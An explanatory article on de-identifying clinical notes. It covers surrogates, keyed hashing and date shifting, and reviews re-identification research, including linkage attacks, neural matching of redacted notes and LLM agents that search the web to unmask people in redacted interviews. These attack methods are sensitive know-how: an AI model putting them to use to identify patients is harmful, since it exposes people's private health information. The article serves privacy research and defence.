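| Keyed pseudonyms and shifted dates | P-7C41, MRN R-E09A. Admitted 8 February 2024 under Dr D-31B8. Son P-A652 brought her in. Surgery delayed to 11 February. |

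The simplest method is to delete the identifier. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* describes a large public collection of hospital records in which three underscores replace each identifier in the notes. A placeholder such as "[DATE]" also shows what kind of detail is missing. With either method, the dates are gone, so a researcher studying delayed operations can't use them to work out that a patient waited three days for surgery.

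Surrogates (realistic invented values) make the text read like an ordinary note. In this example, though, the software invented each date separately, so Joan Whitlock's operation is dated before her admission. The last version is harder to read, but it keeps the three-day delay because the software moved both dates by the same amount.

### One pseudonym per person

A patient's record may contain hundreds of notes, and researchers need to know which ones belong together. The software therefore has to replace a name such as Ellen Parkinson with the same substitute in every note. It could keep a table of names and substitutes, but anyone who obtained the table could identify every patient in it.

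A keyed hash makes the table unnecessary. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and there is no practical way to calculate the text from the string. A hash without a key still offers little protection, because an outsider can hash every likely value and compare the results. Ellen Parkinson's record number has seven digits, so there are only ten million possibilities, which an ordinary laptop could try in seconds. To prevent this, the hospital includes a secret key in the calculation:

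pseudonym = HMAC(key, "ellen parkinson")

HMAC-SHA256, a common choice, combines the key with the text and hashes them, then combines the key with the result and hashes again. Someone without the key cannot calculate the pseudonym for a guessed name. The hospital can use the output as a code, or as a number that picks an invented name from a list. *Development of an Open-Source Annotated Glaucoma Medication Dataset From Clinical Notes* used a similar method, adding secret characters, known as a salt, to patients' record numbers before hashing them.

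A hash gives unrelated results for "Ellen Parkinson" and "ELLEN PARKINSON", so the software has to standardise names first. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, ignored capitals and removed titles and punctuation. This turns both "Mrs Parkinson" and "Mr Parkinson" into "parkinson", so a mother and son would share a pseudonym, while "Ellen Parkinson" would get a different one. In a large collection of emails, 37.7% of people's pseudonyms changed between documents. Treating more variants of a name as the same would reduce these changes but give more unrelated people the same pseudonym.

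Encryption is another way to replace record numbers. In the SHIELD collection, Posada and colleagues used format-preserving encryption, which turns a seven-digit number into another seven-digit number. Unlike hashing, this encryption can be reversed by anyone who has the key.

### Restoring the originals after a model replies

A hospital that sends a note to an outside language model usually wants a reply about the real patient. Its software can replace the identifiers, keep a list of the replacements, send the altered note, and restore the identifiers in the reply. The company running the model never receives the list. Builtjes, Bosma and colleagues (2026), in *GHMSCHRFT*, describe a Dutch program that produces such a list, with the position of every replacement.

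Restoring the original names by search and replace can go wrong in two ways. If the surrogate name is "Joan Whitlock" and the model writes "Mrs Whitlock", a search for the full name would miss it and leave the invented name in a letter to the patient. Searching for the surname alone can change text that isn't a name. If "Bell" had replaced the surname "Parkinson" and the reply mentioned Bell's palsy, the search would produce "Parkinson's palsy", a disease that does not exist. Numbered placeholders such as [PERSON_1] avoid both problems if the model copies them correctly. A plain [PERSON] would not work because the software could not tell the patient from her son.

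Shifted dates are easier to convert back because the software needs only the size of the shift. If the model generates a review date of 25 February 2024, two weeks after the operation in the altered note, the software can calculate the real date, 31 March 2025, even though neither date was in the original note.

### Shifting dates

To shift dates, the software adds the same number of days, d, to every date in a patient's record. This keeps the gap between any two dates the same, so 14 March and 17 March are still three days apart after the shift. In the table above, d is −400. Hellemans and colleagues recommend shifting dates by more than a year in either direction, using a different shift for each patient or hospital stay. If the hospital may need the real dates again, it should store the shift separately from the notes.

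Vague dates require more care. If a note says "May 2023" and the shift is ten days, MedDeID, Hellemans and colleagues' program, shifts the whole month so that it runs from 11 May to 10 June, and writes "May/June 2023". Choosing a single day, such as 15 May, would invent detail that the doctor never recorded. MedDeID also keeps more detail for young patients' ages. Whole years are enough for an older adult, but "0 years old" would hide the difference between a newborn and a ten-month-old.

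Even when people had marked every date and age correctly, MedDeID failed to transform 0.8% of them properly in hospital notes and 3.0% in general-practice notes, mostly because their formats were unusual or invalid. When the program detected the dates and ages itself, the failure rates were 3.4% and 6.0%.

Text the software leaves in place can reveal the shift. Suppose a nurse's entry on the day of Ellen Parkinson's operation mentions St Patrick's Day. The altered date is 11 February 2024, but St Patrick's Day is always 17 March, so only a few shifts are possible, one for each plausible year. If the entry also mentions the day was a Monday, 2025 is the only recent year that fits. A reader could then restore every other date in her record by adding 400 days. For this reason, the program described in *Automated de-identification of free-text medical records* removes the names of common holidays.

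Even after holidays are removed, the working week can help a reader narrow down the date shift. Hellemans and colleagues found that staff had written 91.4% of 4,770 hospital notes between Monday and Friday. After a shift of −400 days, a long record would have the fewest notes on Fridays and Saturdays, so a reader could rule out six-sevenths of the possible shifts. Shifting by whole weeks keeps the weekdays realistic, but a reader who notices this can rule out just as many. No calendar rule would help with the footbridge collapse, because any newspaper report of it would give the true date of admission.

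The risk may still be small for most patients. Hellemans and colleagues cite an audit of more than 130 million notes at the University of California, San Francisco, which estimated that shifted dates left fewer than 0.025% of patients at risk of re-identification. With 2.75 million patients, that could be nearly 700 people.

### Hiding missed names among invented ones

If the software misses "Daniel" in a note full of placeholders, "Son Daniel" is the only name left, so any reader will realise it is real. In a note with surrogates, Daniel appears beside Joan Whitlock and Peter Lund, and the reader cannot easily tell which of the three names is real. Carrell, Malin and colleagues proposed this idea in 2013 as "hiding in plain sight". *Exploring the Privacy-Preserving Properties of Word Embeddings* similarly argues that surrogates give a hospital plausible deniability about any particular record.

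Malin (2014), in *Enabling Oncology Research Through De-identification*, summarises the first test, on about 130 cancer notes. The researchers weakened their detector so that it would miss enough identifiers to study. Two reviewers then looked for 47 missed identifiers of the kinds HIPAA covers. One made seven guesses, all wrong, while the other made 62 and found six. They did better with clinicians' names, each finding four of the nine that remained.

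In a larger 2020 test, which Builtjes and colleagues cite in support of the method, four readers searched 200 notes from two health systems for missed identifiers. On average, they found 26.8% of them, and 37.2% of their guesses were right. Readers from the hospitals that wrote the notes found 32%, compared with 22% for outsiders, so familiarity with a hospital seems to help.

Builtjes and colleagues ran the newest test, on 100 Dutch reports. Half were reports in which their detector had missed something, but one of the researchers judged that in 32 of these, no reader could recognise what remained, such as a single digit of a date. This left 21 missed identifiers among 1,039 surrogates. Together, five readers found only five of these 21 identifiers, and each reader made between 24 and 55 wrong guesses.

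Someone who guessed at random which names, dates and numbers were real would be right 2.0% of the time (21 of the 1,060). The readers did no better than that. However, 21 real identifiers are too few to measure the risk precisely. The best reader found three of them (14%, 95% confidence interval 3% to 36%).

Software can find more of the missed identifiers than people can. In a "parrot attack", the attacker imitates the hospital's de-identification process. In a 2019 test on 800 outpatient notes, researchers marked everything that looked like an identifier in half of the notes, trained a tagger on those marks and ran it on the other half. If their tagger missed a name, the hospital's tagger had probably missed it too, which suggested that the name was real. The researchers correctly picked out 211 of 310 missed identifiers (68%) and wrongly suspected 191 surrogates, so just over half of their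 suspicions were right, though they could not tell which ones.

Using the same surrogate throughout a note can also help a reader spot a real name that was left in. If a note mentions "Sara" five times and "Sandy" once, a careful reader may suspect that Sandy is the patient's real name. *A Markov Chain Replacement Strategy for Surrogate Identifiers* (Osborne, Trotter and colleagues, 2025) therefore tested ways of varying the surrogate within a note.

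| Method | Replacements for six mentions of one patient |
|---|---|
| Consistent | Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara, Sara |
| Random | Kim, Nisha, Cathy, Maria, Hannah, Lin |
| Markov | Sara, Sara, Ann, Maria, Maria, Maria |

At each mention of an identifier, software using the Markov method has an even chance of keeping the last surrogate or choosing a new one. Some surrogates therefore occur several times, so a real name the software missed twice does not stand out. Osborne and colleagues counted a note as leaking if it contained more missed identifiers of one kind than repeats of the most common surrogate. In simulations on Alabama hospital notes with 0.1% of identifiers missed, 27.1% of notes leaked with consistent surrogates and 0.1% with the Markov method. They also cite another group's test on 400 discharge summaries, in which names leaked at an average rate of 13.1% with random surrogates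 and 3.8% with the Markov method.

These results depend on the strict assumption that readers will notice every missed identifier when the surrogates are consistent. Readers in the tests above overlooked most missed identifiers. The Markov method also makes a note confusing, because the same patient may be Sara in one paragraph and Maria in the next, which would defeat the purpose of giving each person one pseudonym.

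Surrogates also have to match patients' demographics. *The Stanford Medicine data science ecosystem for clinical and translational research* reported that Stanford's software matched surrogate names to a patient's gender but not to their ethnicity. If most surrogates are common American names, a missed Bengali name could stand out. Some detectors also miss such names more often, so these patients' real names could be both more likely to remain in the notes and easier to recognize there.

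No choice of surrogate protects against someone who already knows the family. A neighbour of Ellen Parkinson can search the notes for "Daniel" and "footbridge" without working out which names are real. Malin gives the similar example of a note that mentions "the Senator's wife", a phrase that contains no name to replace.

### Comparing surrogates and placeholders on the same notes

Most studies measure privacy and usefulness on different documents, which makes it hard to compare what is lost with each form of replacement. Maier and colleagues measured both on the same documents. They ran 15 detectors and produced three versions of every document: the original, one with surrogates chosen by a keyed hash, and one with placeholders such as [PERSON]. They replaced the same spans in the last two versions, so any difference between those two came from the form of replacement.

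The researchers recommend removing everything that any of 13 detectors finds. They left out the two slowest language models, which had not improved detection.

| Collection | Documents | Recall for people | Other text left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German discharge letters | 400 | 99.98% | 86.9% |
| English court judgments | 1,268 | 99.6% | 85.0% |
| News and other text in English, Chinese and Arabic | 5,994 | 93.5% | 93.2% |
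| Emails from the company Enron | 58,636 | 99.1% | 62.4% |

Only the discharge letters are clinical, and their names are artificial because the researchers inserted them into already de-identified letters. The software missed one of 2,800 mentions of people in these letters, but 9.5% of the letters still contained an identifier of some kind. Dates made up 84.7% of the marked words, but the researchers deliberately left them unchanged and excluded them from the scores. A hospital that released such letters would also have to shift the dates.

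Maier and colleagues measured usefulness by running the same programs on the original and altered letters. One program, which extracted medications, scored 0.371 on the original letters. When the researchers used surrogates to replace only what at least eight of the 15 detectors had found, the score fell to 0.364, a difference that could be due to chance. When they replaced everything that any detector had found, the drop was 0.020, which was unlikely to be due to chance. This is a weak test of how much medication information the text lost, because the program did poorly even on the original letters. Malin cites an earlier study of about 3,500 notes from a Cincinnati children's hospital, in which a better extractor had an F1 of 92.6% on the original notes and between 92.5% and 92.7% after de-identification.

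The second program labelled the sections of a letter, such as the diagnosis or the medical history. It scored 0.749 on the original letters, and its score fell by 0.072 with surrogates and by 0.038 with placeholders. One possible reason is that the de-identification software replaced many words that were not identifiers. If it mistakes "Parkinson's" for a name, a surrogate can turn "Parkinson's disease" into "Whitlock's disease", whereas a placeholder leaves an obvious gap.

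Maier and colleagues conclude that surrogates are better for tasks that depend on individual words, and placeholders for tasks that depend on the whole document. The evidence for the first claim is thin and comes mainly from a name-finding program. Its results on the original and altered letters agreed at 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders. As the researchers acknowledge, the program never recognises [PERSON] as a name, so the second score is weak evidence of lost meaning.

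They also tried to identify people in the altered text. One attack matched the most common surrogates to the most common names on a public list, but identified nobody. Another, called linkage, compared the words around a person in one document with the words around people in other documents, and ranked the most likely matches. In the emails, linkage worked better when the detectors found fewer names.

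| Emails | Recall for people | Correct person ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Remove what any of the 13 detectors finds | 99.1% | 0.93% |
| Remove what at least two detectors find | 83.1% | 5.09% |
| Remove only what every detector finds | 4.4% | 25.51% |
| Original text | None removed | 71.98% |

When the researchers trained the linkage program on labelled examples, its success rate after the most thorough removal rose from 0.93% to 3.94%. Guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time.

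The discharge letters provide much weaker evidence. Linkage succeeded for only 2.73% of queries on the original letters, partly because more than half of the people appeared in just one letter. After replacement, linkage succeeded for no queries without training and 0.71% with training, which is consistent with guessing. This result reflects the letters more than the protection, and linkage could succeed more often at a hospital with many notes per patient.

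In a third attack, a language model had to choose a person's name from ten candidates. It chose correctly 11% of the time on court judgments with surrogates and 34% of the time with placeholders, although the same names had been removed from both versions. The researchers suggest that the model had memorized the published judgments and that a false name distracted it. An attacker can remove this advantage of surrogates by replacing them with [PERSON] first. On the discharge letters, which are not public, the model did no better than guessing with either version.

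In a post about the study, also titled *The Text Beside the Image*, Maier (2026) advises hospitals to "spend on recall, not on cleverer replacement". Osborne and colleagues conclude almost the opposite, that a better choice of surrogates can protect patients more than raising recall from 95% to 99%. They considered a reader who has to guess which name is real, while the Erlangen attacks also used the surrounding text. Maier's advice seems safer, because a real name left among surrogates is still visible to anyone who knows it. Surrogates are a useful backup for the names that removal misses.

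### When software removes clinical text

In the Erlangen study, the most thorough setting changed about 13% of the ordinary text in the discharge letters. How much this matters depends on which words the software changes.

Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, examined the loss of clinical information in 204 referral letters to rheumatologists in Alberta and 2,000 discharge summaries from the public MIMIC-III collection. In both sets, invented identifiers had replaced the originals. For each program, a computer scientist and a physician reviewed 500 randomly chosen words that the program had wrongly removed, and decided whether each removal changed clinically relevant information.

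The last column below is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of wrong removals by the share that changed clinical information and dividing by the number of documents.

| Documents | Program | Words wrongly removed | Share that changed clinical information | Such changes per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Deidentify, adapted | 18,485 | 4.4% | 4.0 |
| Letters | ClinicalBERT with Presidio | 29,609 | 2.8% | 4.1 |
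| Letters | Llama 3.3 70B | 2,404 | 17.8% | 2.1 |
| Summaries | Deidentify | 31,381 | 88.8% | 13.9 |
| Summaries | ClinicalBERT | 16,532 | 52.6% | 4.3 |
| Summaries | Llama 3.3 70B | 50,158 | 50.4% | 12.6 |

On the letters, Llama's mistakes were the most likely to change clinical information, but it made so few that it probably did the least damage overall. On the summaries, Llama did almost as much damage as Deidentify, an older program that combines a neural tagger with patterns. ClinicalBERT had an advantage on the summaries because its developers had trained it on notes from the same collection. Physicians judged 68% to 87% of the clinical changes to be serious, depending on the program and the documents.

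Much lower rates of over-removal are possible. Builtjes and colleagues trained their detector on local reports, and only 110 of its 6,734 detections did not overlap a real identifier, or about one for every 12 reports. Some of these were clinical numbers wrongly labeled as ages. Surrogates hide such errors as well as missed names, because the clinical number would be replaced with a different but plausible one that a researcher would have no reason to doubt.

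Reviewing every removal by hand is too slow for a large archive, so researchers have looked for an automatic measure. An earlier one uses a language model to predict which diagnosis codes apply to a note before and after de-identification. If A and B are the two sets of codes, the score is

J = |A ∩ B| ÷ |A ∪ B|,

the number of codes in both sets divided by the number in either. Suppose that the model assigns Ellen Parkinson's original note three codes, for hip fracture, acquired haemophilia A and Parkinson's disease. If the software deletes "Parkinson's" and the model no longer assigns that code, J falls to 2/3. If the software instead deletes the dose of her medicine or the fact that she walks with a frame, all three codes stay the same and J is a perfect 1. Diagnosis codes do not cover most of what a note records about treatment, test results, family or work.

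Aghakasiri and colleagues propose a measure called Clinical Information Retention Evaluation (CIRE). Their program aligns the original note with the de-identified one, splits both into matching pieces of 20 tokens, and uses a Llama 3 model to check whether each change altered clinically meaningful information. The score is the share of the text without such a change.

The researchers tuned CIRE's instructions on 20 letters, then compared both measures with human judgements on 10 other letters and 10 summaries. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relationship. For the letters, the correlation was 0.78 for CIRE and −0.34 for the older, code-based measure, so letters that kept more clinical information tended to score worse on that measure. For the summaries, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.04.

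CIRE is better than comparing codes but not yet reliable enough to replace human review. Its agreement with people was weakest on summaries that Llama 3.3 de-identified, with a correlation of 0.33. On the full set of letters, all three programs scored in the mid-90s even though they made very different numbers of mistakes. CIRE also gives a lost dose the same weight as a minor change, so a hospital would still need a clinician to compare a sample of the cleaned notes with the originals.

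## Can a patient be recognised from a note after its identifiers are removed?

Even if software removed all ten identifiers from Ellen Parkinson's note, her neighbour would still recognise her from the footbridge collapse. A stranger would need to match the note to a second source that names her, such as a newspaper report or a public register. Researchers call this matching a linkage attack. Its success depends on how many details the two sources share and how many other people those details fit.

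### From a voter list to a hospital record

The best-known linkage attack used tables rather than clinical notes. In the 1990s, many US states released hospital data without patients' names but often with their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which cost $20 and gave the same three details beside each voter's name and address. In *Matching Known Patients to Health Records in Washington State Data*, Sweeney (2013) recalls using such a list to find the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts.

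Three ordinary details are enough to single someone out because they can combine in so many ways. Cambridge voters had five ZIP codes, two sexes and about 36,500 possible birth dates, which makes about 365,000 combinations for only 54,805 people. If voters were spread evenly over the combinations, about 86% of them would have one that nobody else had. The true share would be lower because voters cluster in certain ages and districts.

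Sweeney used counts from the 1990 census to estimate how many people in the whole country were likely to be unique.

| Details known | Share of the US population likely to be unique |
|---|---|
| Five-digit ZIP code, sex and date of birth | 87% |
| Town or city, sex and date of birth | 53% |
| County, sex and date of birth | 18% |

Golle repeated the calculation with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and put the first figure at 63%. Both figures measure uniqueness, but an attacker also needs a list that contains the patient. A voter list can't identify a patient who has never registered to vote, even one with an unusual birth date.

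### Why notes hold more to link

Clinical notes have no fixed columns, which makes it hard to apply k-anonymity to them and hard to measure their re-identification risk. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025), in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, give the examples of a patient who left prison on a particular date and one who lives on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift, a detail for which hospital databases have no column. They conclude that nobody can calculate the risk for free text as they would for a table, because the number of such details varies between notes and is unknown until someone reads or structures the text.

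Suppose New Hampshire has 6,000 women aged 90 or older, and one in 1,000 of them used to be a judge. Age, sex and occupation then leave six candidates. Ellen Parkinson's hip fracture would probably reduce the six to one, but only for someone who can find out which of them broke a hip. A detail in a note helps an attacker identify the patient only if the attacker remembers it or can find it in another source.

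A patient is easier to recognise from several notes than from one. Ford and colleagues describe a Scottish project that searched a year of discharge summaries from three Edinburgh hospitals for revealing details. Some details, such as a divorce, would not identify a patient on their own, but the risk of identification grew when a patient had several records. This matters for language models because developers often want a patient's whole history.

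### Matching redacted notes to patient profiles

*DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024), from Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, was an early attempt to measure the risk with neural networks. The researchers tried to match each note about a patient with heart failure to the right patient's profile, which could include date of birth, sex, race, address and record number, among other details.

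One network turned each note x into a list of numbers, g(x), and another turned each profile y into a list of the same length, f(y). The program multiplied the two lists item by item and added up the results, which gives a high score when they are similar. It then converted the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(y)·g(x)) ÷ Σ exp(f(y′)·g(x)),

where the sum runs over all the profiles. Training adjusted both networks to raise the probability of the correct patient.

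With almost nothing masked, the re-identification program matched about 90% of notes to the right patient. Morris and colleagues then masked more and more of the text with three de-identification tools. The most effective was a tagger based on ClinicalBERT. After it had masked over 20% of the text, the re-identification program still matched 9% of notes to the right patient among several thousand, whereas a random guess would almost never be right.

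The 9% probably overstates the risk for ordinary notes. For each patient, the researchers chose the note whose opening contained the most profile details. When they had taken the first note on file instead, accuracy was 5%, apparently before any masking. Choosing richer notes raised it to 16%, and giving the networks more of each note eventually brought it to 90%. The attacker also had unusual advantages, including a profile of every patient and tens of thousands of training notes that the same software had redacted. Few outsiders would have all of this, but a hospital does and could use the method to audit its own notes, as Morris and colleagues intended.

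It is also unclear how many of the matches depended on clinical details. About half of the successful matches on heavily masked notes relied on quasi-identifiers. In one case, only one patient in the database had a particular combination of age, sex and home city. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove cities, so software that caught the city would have prevented that match. Some of the other matches may have come from record numbers or addresses that the software missed, since the profiles included those too.

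### The New York University study

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, argue that better software cannot solve the problem. They describe how a note comes about with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects:

- identity → birth date, ZIP code and other listed identifiers → note
- identity → diagnoses and other medical details → note
- identity → hobbies and other details that no rule lists → note

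De-identification removes direct identifiers, but other details in a note can still help identify the patient. In one research example, software removes a patient's birth date and ZIP code but leaves in that she is pregnant and loves dressage. The pregnancy indicates her sex and rough age, and the expensive hobby suggests a wealthy neighbourhood. The researchers call this a paradox because the medical details that make a note useful also carry information about the patient's identity.

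If who you are affects which diseases you get, a list of your diseases contains some information about who you are. However, the graph cannot show how much. A pregnancy narrows the candidates to millions of women, while only a handful of patients would match a diagnosis of acquired haemophilia A.

Jiang and colleagues collected 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, and removed identifiers with Philter. They then trained a BERT model to predict where in the city each patient lived. They scored it by AUROC, which here is the chance that the model rates a random resident of a borough as more likely to live there than a random patient from elsewhere. Guessing would score 0.5.

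| What the model read | AUROC for borough |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 0.586 |
| Note after Philter | 0.784 |
| Original note | 0.828 |

Jiang and colleagues conclude from the small gap between the last two scores that most of the re-identification risk comes from content that hospitals consider safe to share. The gap doesn't support this conclusion, because the scores measure only how well a model guesses the patient's borough. An original note that contains the patient's name identifies the patient even if the model gets the borough wrong. The score for original notes is also surprisingly low. A model that could read a home address should almost always get the borough right, so probably either many of the notes had no address or the model failed to use the addresses that were there.

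Some of the signal in the cleaned notes may come from identifiers that Philter missed or only partly removed, as it often did in Burkin's tests. A leftover "Brooklyn" would reveal the borough, and so might the name of a local clinic, which many hospitals would leave in. The researchers did not measure this effect, but they could do so by having people remove the remaining identifiers from a sample of notes and then rerunning the model. Until someone does, the score for diagnosis alone is the clearest evidence of what clinical content reveals, and it is only a little better than guessing.

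### From six guesses to one patient

The researchers also simulated a full linkage attack. Their models predicted six attributes from each cleaned note: the patient's sex (two possible values), borough (six, including "others"), area income (two) and type of insurance (two), and the year (ten) and month (twelve) of the note. Predictions of sex were more than 99.7% accurate, but predictions of the month were only somewhat better than chance. The simulated attacker then looked up everyone in a patient database who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

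Jiang and colleagues used the year and month of a note as a stand-in for the patient's date of birth. These describe the note rather than the patient, so an attacker's database would have to record when each patient had a note. Safe Harbor also allows hospitals to leave the year in, so guessing it correctly is hardly evidence that de-identification failed.

The chance of finding the right patient is

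risk = P(the group contains the patient) × 1 ÷ (number of people in the group).

If all six guesses are right for 17% of patients, and 50 people in the database match those guesses, the risk is 0.17 × 1/50, or 0.34%. The attacker could allow two boroughs instead of one, which would make the group more likely to include the patient but also make it larger. The researchers tried every such setting. The highest risk they found was 0.34%, or about one patient in 294, compared with at most 0.0091% for an attacker who always guessed the most common values.

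Jiang and colleagues apply the 0.34% rate to the 278 million people who live in US cities and warn that accepting such a risk would expose more than 800,000 of them. But the rate depends on the size of the database. The six attributes have 2 × 6 × 2 × 2 × 10 × 12 = 5,760 possible combinations, however many people the database contains. If the database doubles, the number of people who share each combination also doubles on average, and the chance of picking the right person halves.

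The paper doesn't give the size of the database. It assumes that the attacker has the "complete patient population", but the attack covered only the roughly 17,000 patients in the test set. The size can be roughly estimated from the 0.0091% risk reported for guessing the most common values. An attacker who does this always names the same group. In a database of N people, the chance that this group contains the patient is (group size ÷ N), and the chance of then picking the right person is (1 ÷ group size), so the overall risk is 1/N. A risk of 0.0091% therefore implies about 11,000 people, which is much closer to 17,000 than to the full 170,283, for which the risk would be about 0.0006%. The match isn't exact, perhaps because the researchers multiplied the success rates for the six attributes as if they were independent.

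If the database did hold about 17,000 patients, and the guesses stayed equally accurate, the risk would change with its size as follows.

| People in the database | Risk per patient | Expected correct matches if the attacker tries everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 17,000 | 0.34% | 58 |
| 170,000 | 0.034% | 58 |
| 278 million | 0.00002% | 58 |

Even with perfect guesses, the attack could identify at most 5,760 people in the whole country, not 800,000, because a random pick from each group is right once per group on average. An attacker could create more groups, and so identify more people, by using each city's districts in place of New York's boroughs. But to reach the researchers' total at the rate they measured, attackers would need roughly 16,000 separate lists of 17,000 patients each, and would have to know which list each patient was on. The 0.34% rate is a plausible estimate for a thief who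 steals one hospital's patient list, but not for the whole country.

For some patients, however, the attack greatly understates the risk. It would reduce Ellen Parkinson's note to her sex, her district and a few other broad categories, leaving out the judgeship and the footbridge. Jiang and colleagues call their figure a lower bound for a similar reason, since a real attacker could use social media to choose within a group. That would help much more with a judge whose accident was in the newspaper than with a patient who had an uneventful case of pneumonia.

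### The case that the risk is low

Ford and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion in their review, arguing that the risk is "very low" if a hospital de-identifies its notes and keeps them in a secure data environment. Approved researchers can work on records there but need permission to bring in other data or take results out. The team includes staff of Akrivia Health, a company that prepares mental health records for research in this way.

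One review found only six published re-identification attacks on health data, none of which involved clinical text. Researchers carried out most of them to show that such attacks were possible. Only one attack used data that met an existing de-identification standard, and it identified 0.013% of people, or about one in 7,700.

Ford and colleagues also looked for real cases of re-identification and found none. They cite a US study that found no re-identified or harmed patients, although more than 90 million health records were leaked or stolen between 2019 and 2021. They say there are no reports of anyone identifying a patient in MIMIC-III, which researchers have used for years, and they know of no case in the UK.

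The 90 million records are weak evidence, because most came from hospitals' own servers and emails. Such records usually include names, so the thieves had nothing to re-identify. The absence of reports is also limited evidence. Sweeney points out that most people have never heard of the hospital datasets that states release and could not trace a harm back to one. Yoo, Thaler and colleagues, in *Risks to Patient Privacy*, add that recipients who must promise not to re-identify anyone have a reason to keep quiet about weaknesses they find. MIMIC-III is better evidence, because someone would probably have reported a case by now if its patients were easy to identify and many people wanted to identify them.

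The review estimates the risk by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that a reader recognises it among invented ones (surrogates), and that an attacker gets access to the notes. Ford and colleagues consider the second and third close to zero, but in the largest test of surrogates, readers found about a quarter of the missed identifiers. The calculation also leaves out patients like Ellen Parkinson, whose stories identify them even if the software catches every identifier.

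Most of the protection therefore comes from controlling access. The estimate barely applies to notes that a hospital publishes or sends to a company to train a model. Ford and colleagues discuss unique events as a separate way to re-identify patients, but argue that an attacker could use them against only one person at a time. Language models that can search the web make this limit less of an obstacle.

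### Agents that search the web

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a search engine, and decide what to do next based on the results. The first evidence that agents can identify people from redacted text came from interviews about work. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews, with some details redacted, in which professionals described how they used AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, examined the 125 interviews with scientists, 24 of which appeared to mention published work. Agents found the publication for six of those 24. Some were theses, which have only one author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

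Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Patients whose notes a hospital releases under Safe Harbor have usually not given such consent.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11 people, and the researchers judged nine of these matches correct. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the participants, so neither team could fully confirm its results.

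Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, started with 822 people whose identities were known. These people had answered questions about themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their work. A language model used those pages to write an invented interview with each person. The researchers removed direct identifiers and tested 15 combinations of models and settings. The best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. Three models with downloadable weights identified 15% to 28% of the people without searching, from what they had learned in training.

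When the six strongest agents with web access expressed high confidence, they were correct 89% to 97% of the time. An attacker could therefore run an agent on thousands of documents and follow up only the confident answers.

Wen and Li tested several defences on 143 interviews that at least one agent had already identified, so accuracy was high from the start.

| Change to the interviews | Average accuracy | Characters changed |
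|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 0% |
| Mask the remaining named entities | 62.0% | 0.42% |
| Remove passages that a model trained on earlier attacks considers risky | 35.1% | 2.64% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 34.2% | 0.85% |

Masking names of places, organisations and similar entities did little because people had described their jobs and projects in ordinary words. At least one agent still identified 85.3% of the interviews. False details worked better, but would be a poor choice for clinical notes because a researcher might mistake an invented disease for a real one. Removing risky passages seems more promising, but in a note they may contain the rare diagnosis a researcher wants to study.

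Instructing the agents not to identify anyone lowered accuracy to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where an agent withheld the name, it had already found the name in its searches. An attacker who runs a downloadable model can also leave out the instruction.

Wen and Li warn that these figures do not estimate the risk for the general population, since everyone in the test had put personal details online. When they ran agents on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, only 43 matches (3.4%) passed their checks.

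### What carries over to clinical notes

An agent with web search can link a note to a patient only if someone has published some of the same details about that patient. This is much less likely for a patient's blood count than for a scientist's project, which usually appears in a paper under the scientist's name. The best evidence of how often such links are possible comes from Sweeney, who matched newspaper stories to hospital records long before such agents existed.

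Washington State sold its 2011 hospital data to anyone for $50. The 648,384 records had no names, but included each patient's ZIP code, age in months, sex, hospital, month of discharge and diagnoses. Sweeney searched that year's newspapers for stories about people in hospital and found 81 who had been treated in the state, mostly after crashes and assaults. For 35 of them (43%), exactly one record matched the story. A reporter contacted patients to check the matches.

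Searching for a motor vehicle accident code narrowed the search to fewer than 1% of the records. The patient's age, home, hospital and date of admission then separated the people who were left. The records Sweeney matched could reveal much more than the newspaper had. According to Yoo and colleagues, some mentioned drug and alcohol use or sexually transmitted diseases.

Washington tightened access to its data after the study, but many other states believed their data were safer, partly because they did not give ages in months. Yoo and colleagues therefore repeated the test on data from Maine and Vermont, and on versions of the data that they had reduced to the Safe Harbor standard.

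| State | People in the news | Matched in the released data | Matched after Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 244 | 69 (28%) | 8 (3%) |
| Vermont | 47 | 16 (34%) | 5 (11%) |

Safe Harbor prevented 72 of the 85 matches, a strong argument for removing identifiers even though the protection is incomplete. The other 13 people could still be matched using their diagnoses and the few broad details that the standard allows.

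Sweeney started with people whose accidents had made the news, so the 43% in Washington is not the average patient's risk. The 35 matches amount to about one in 18,500 hospital stays. Someone could probably have found more patients this way, since the stories came from only four news sources. A search on social media today might find many more.

Safe Harbor may protect patients who have been in the news less well in notes than in tables. In a table that meets the standard, Ellen Parkinson would be a woman of 90 or older who broke her hip in New Hampshire in 2025, a description that fits many others. Her note still mentions the footbridge collapse, and an agent could probably find a newspaper report of it within minutes. Lermen and colleagues argue that language models mostly use the same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a much lower cost. If so, attackers could afford to search for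 patients who would not have interested an investigator.

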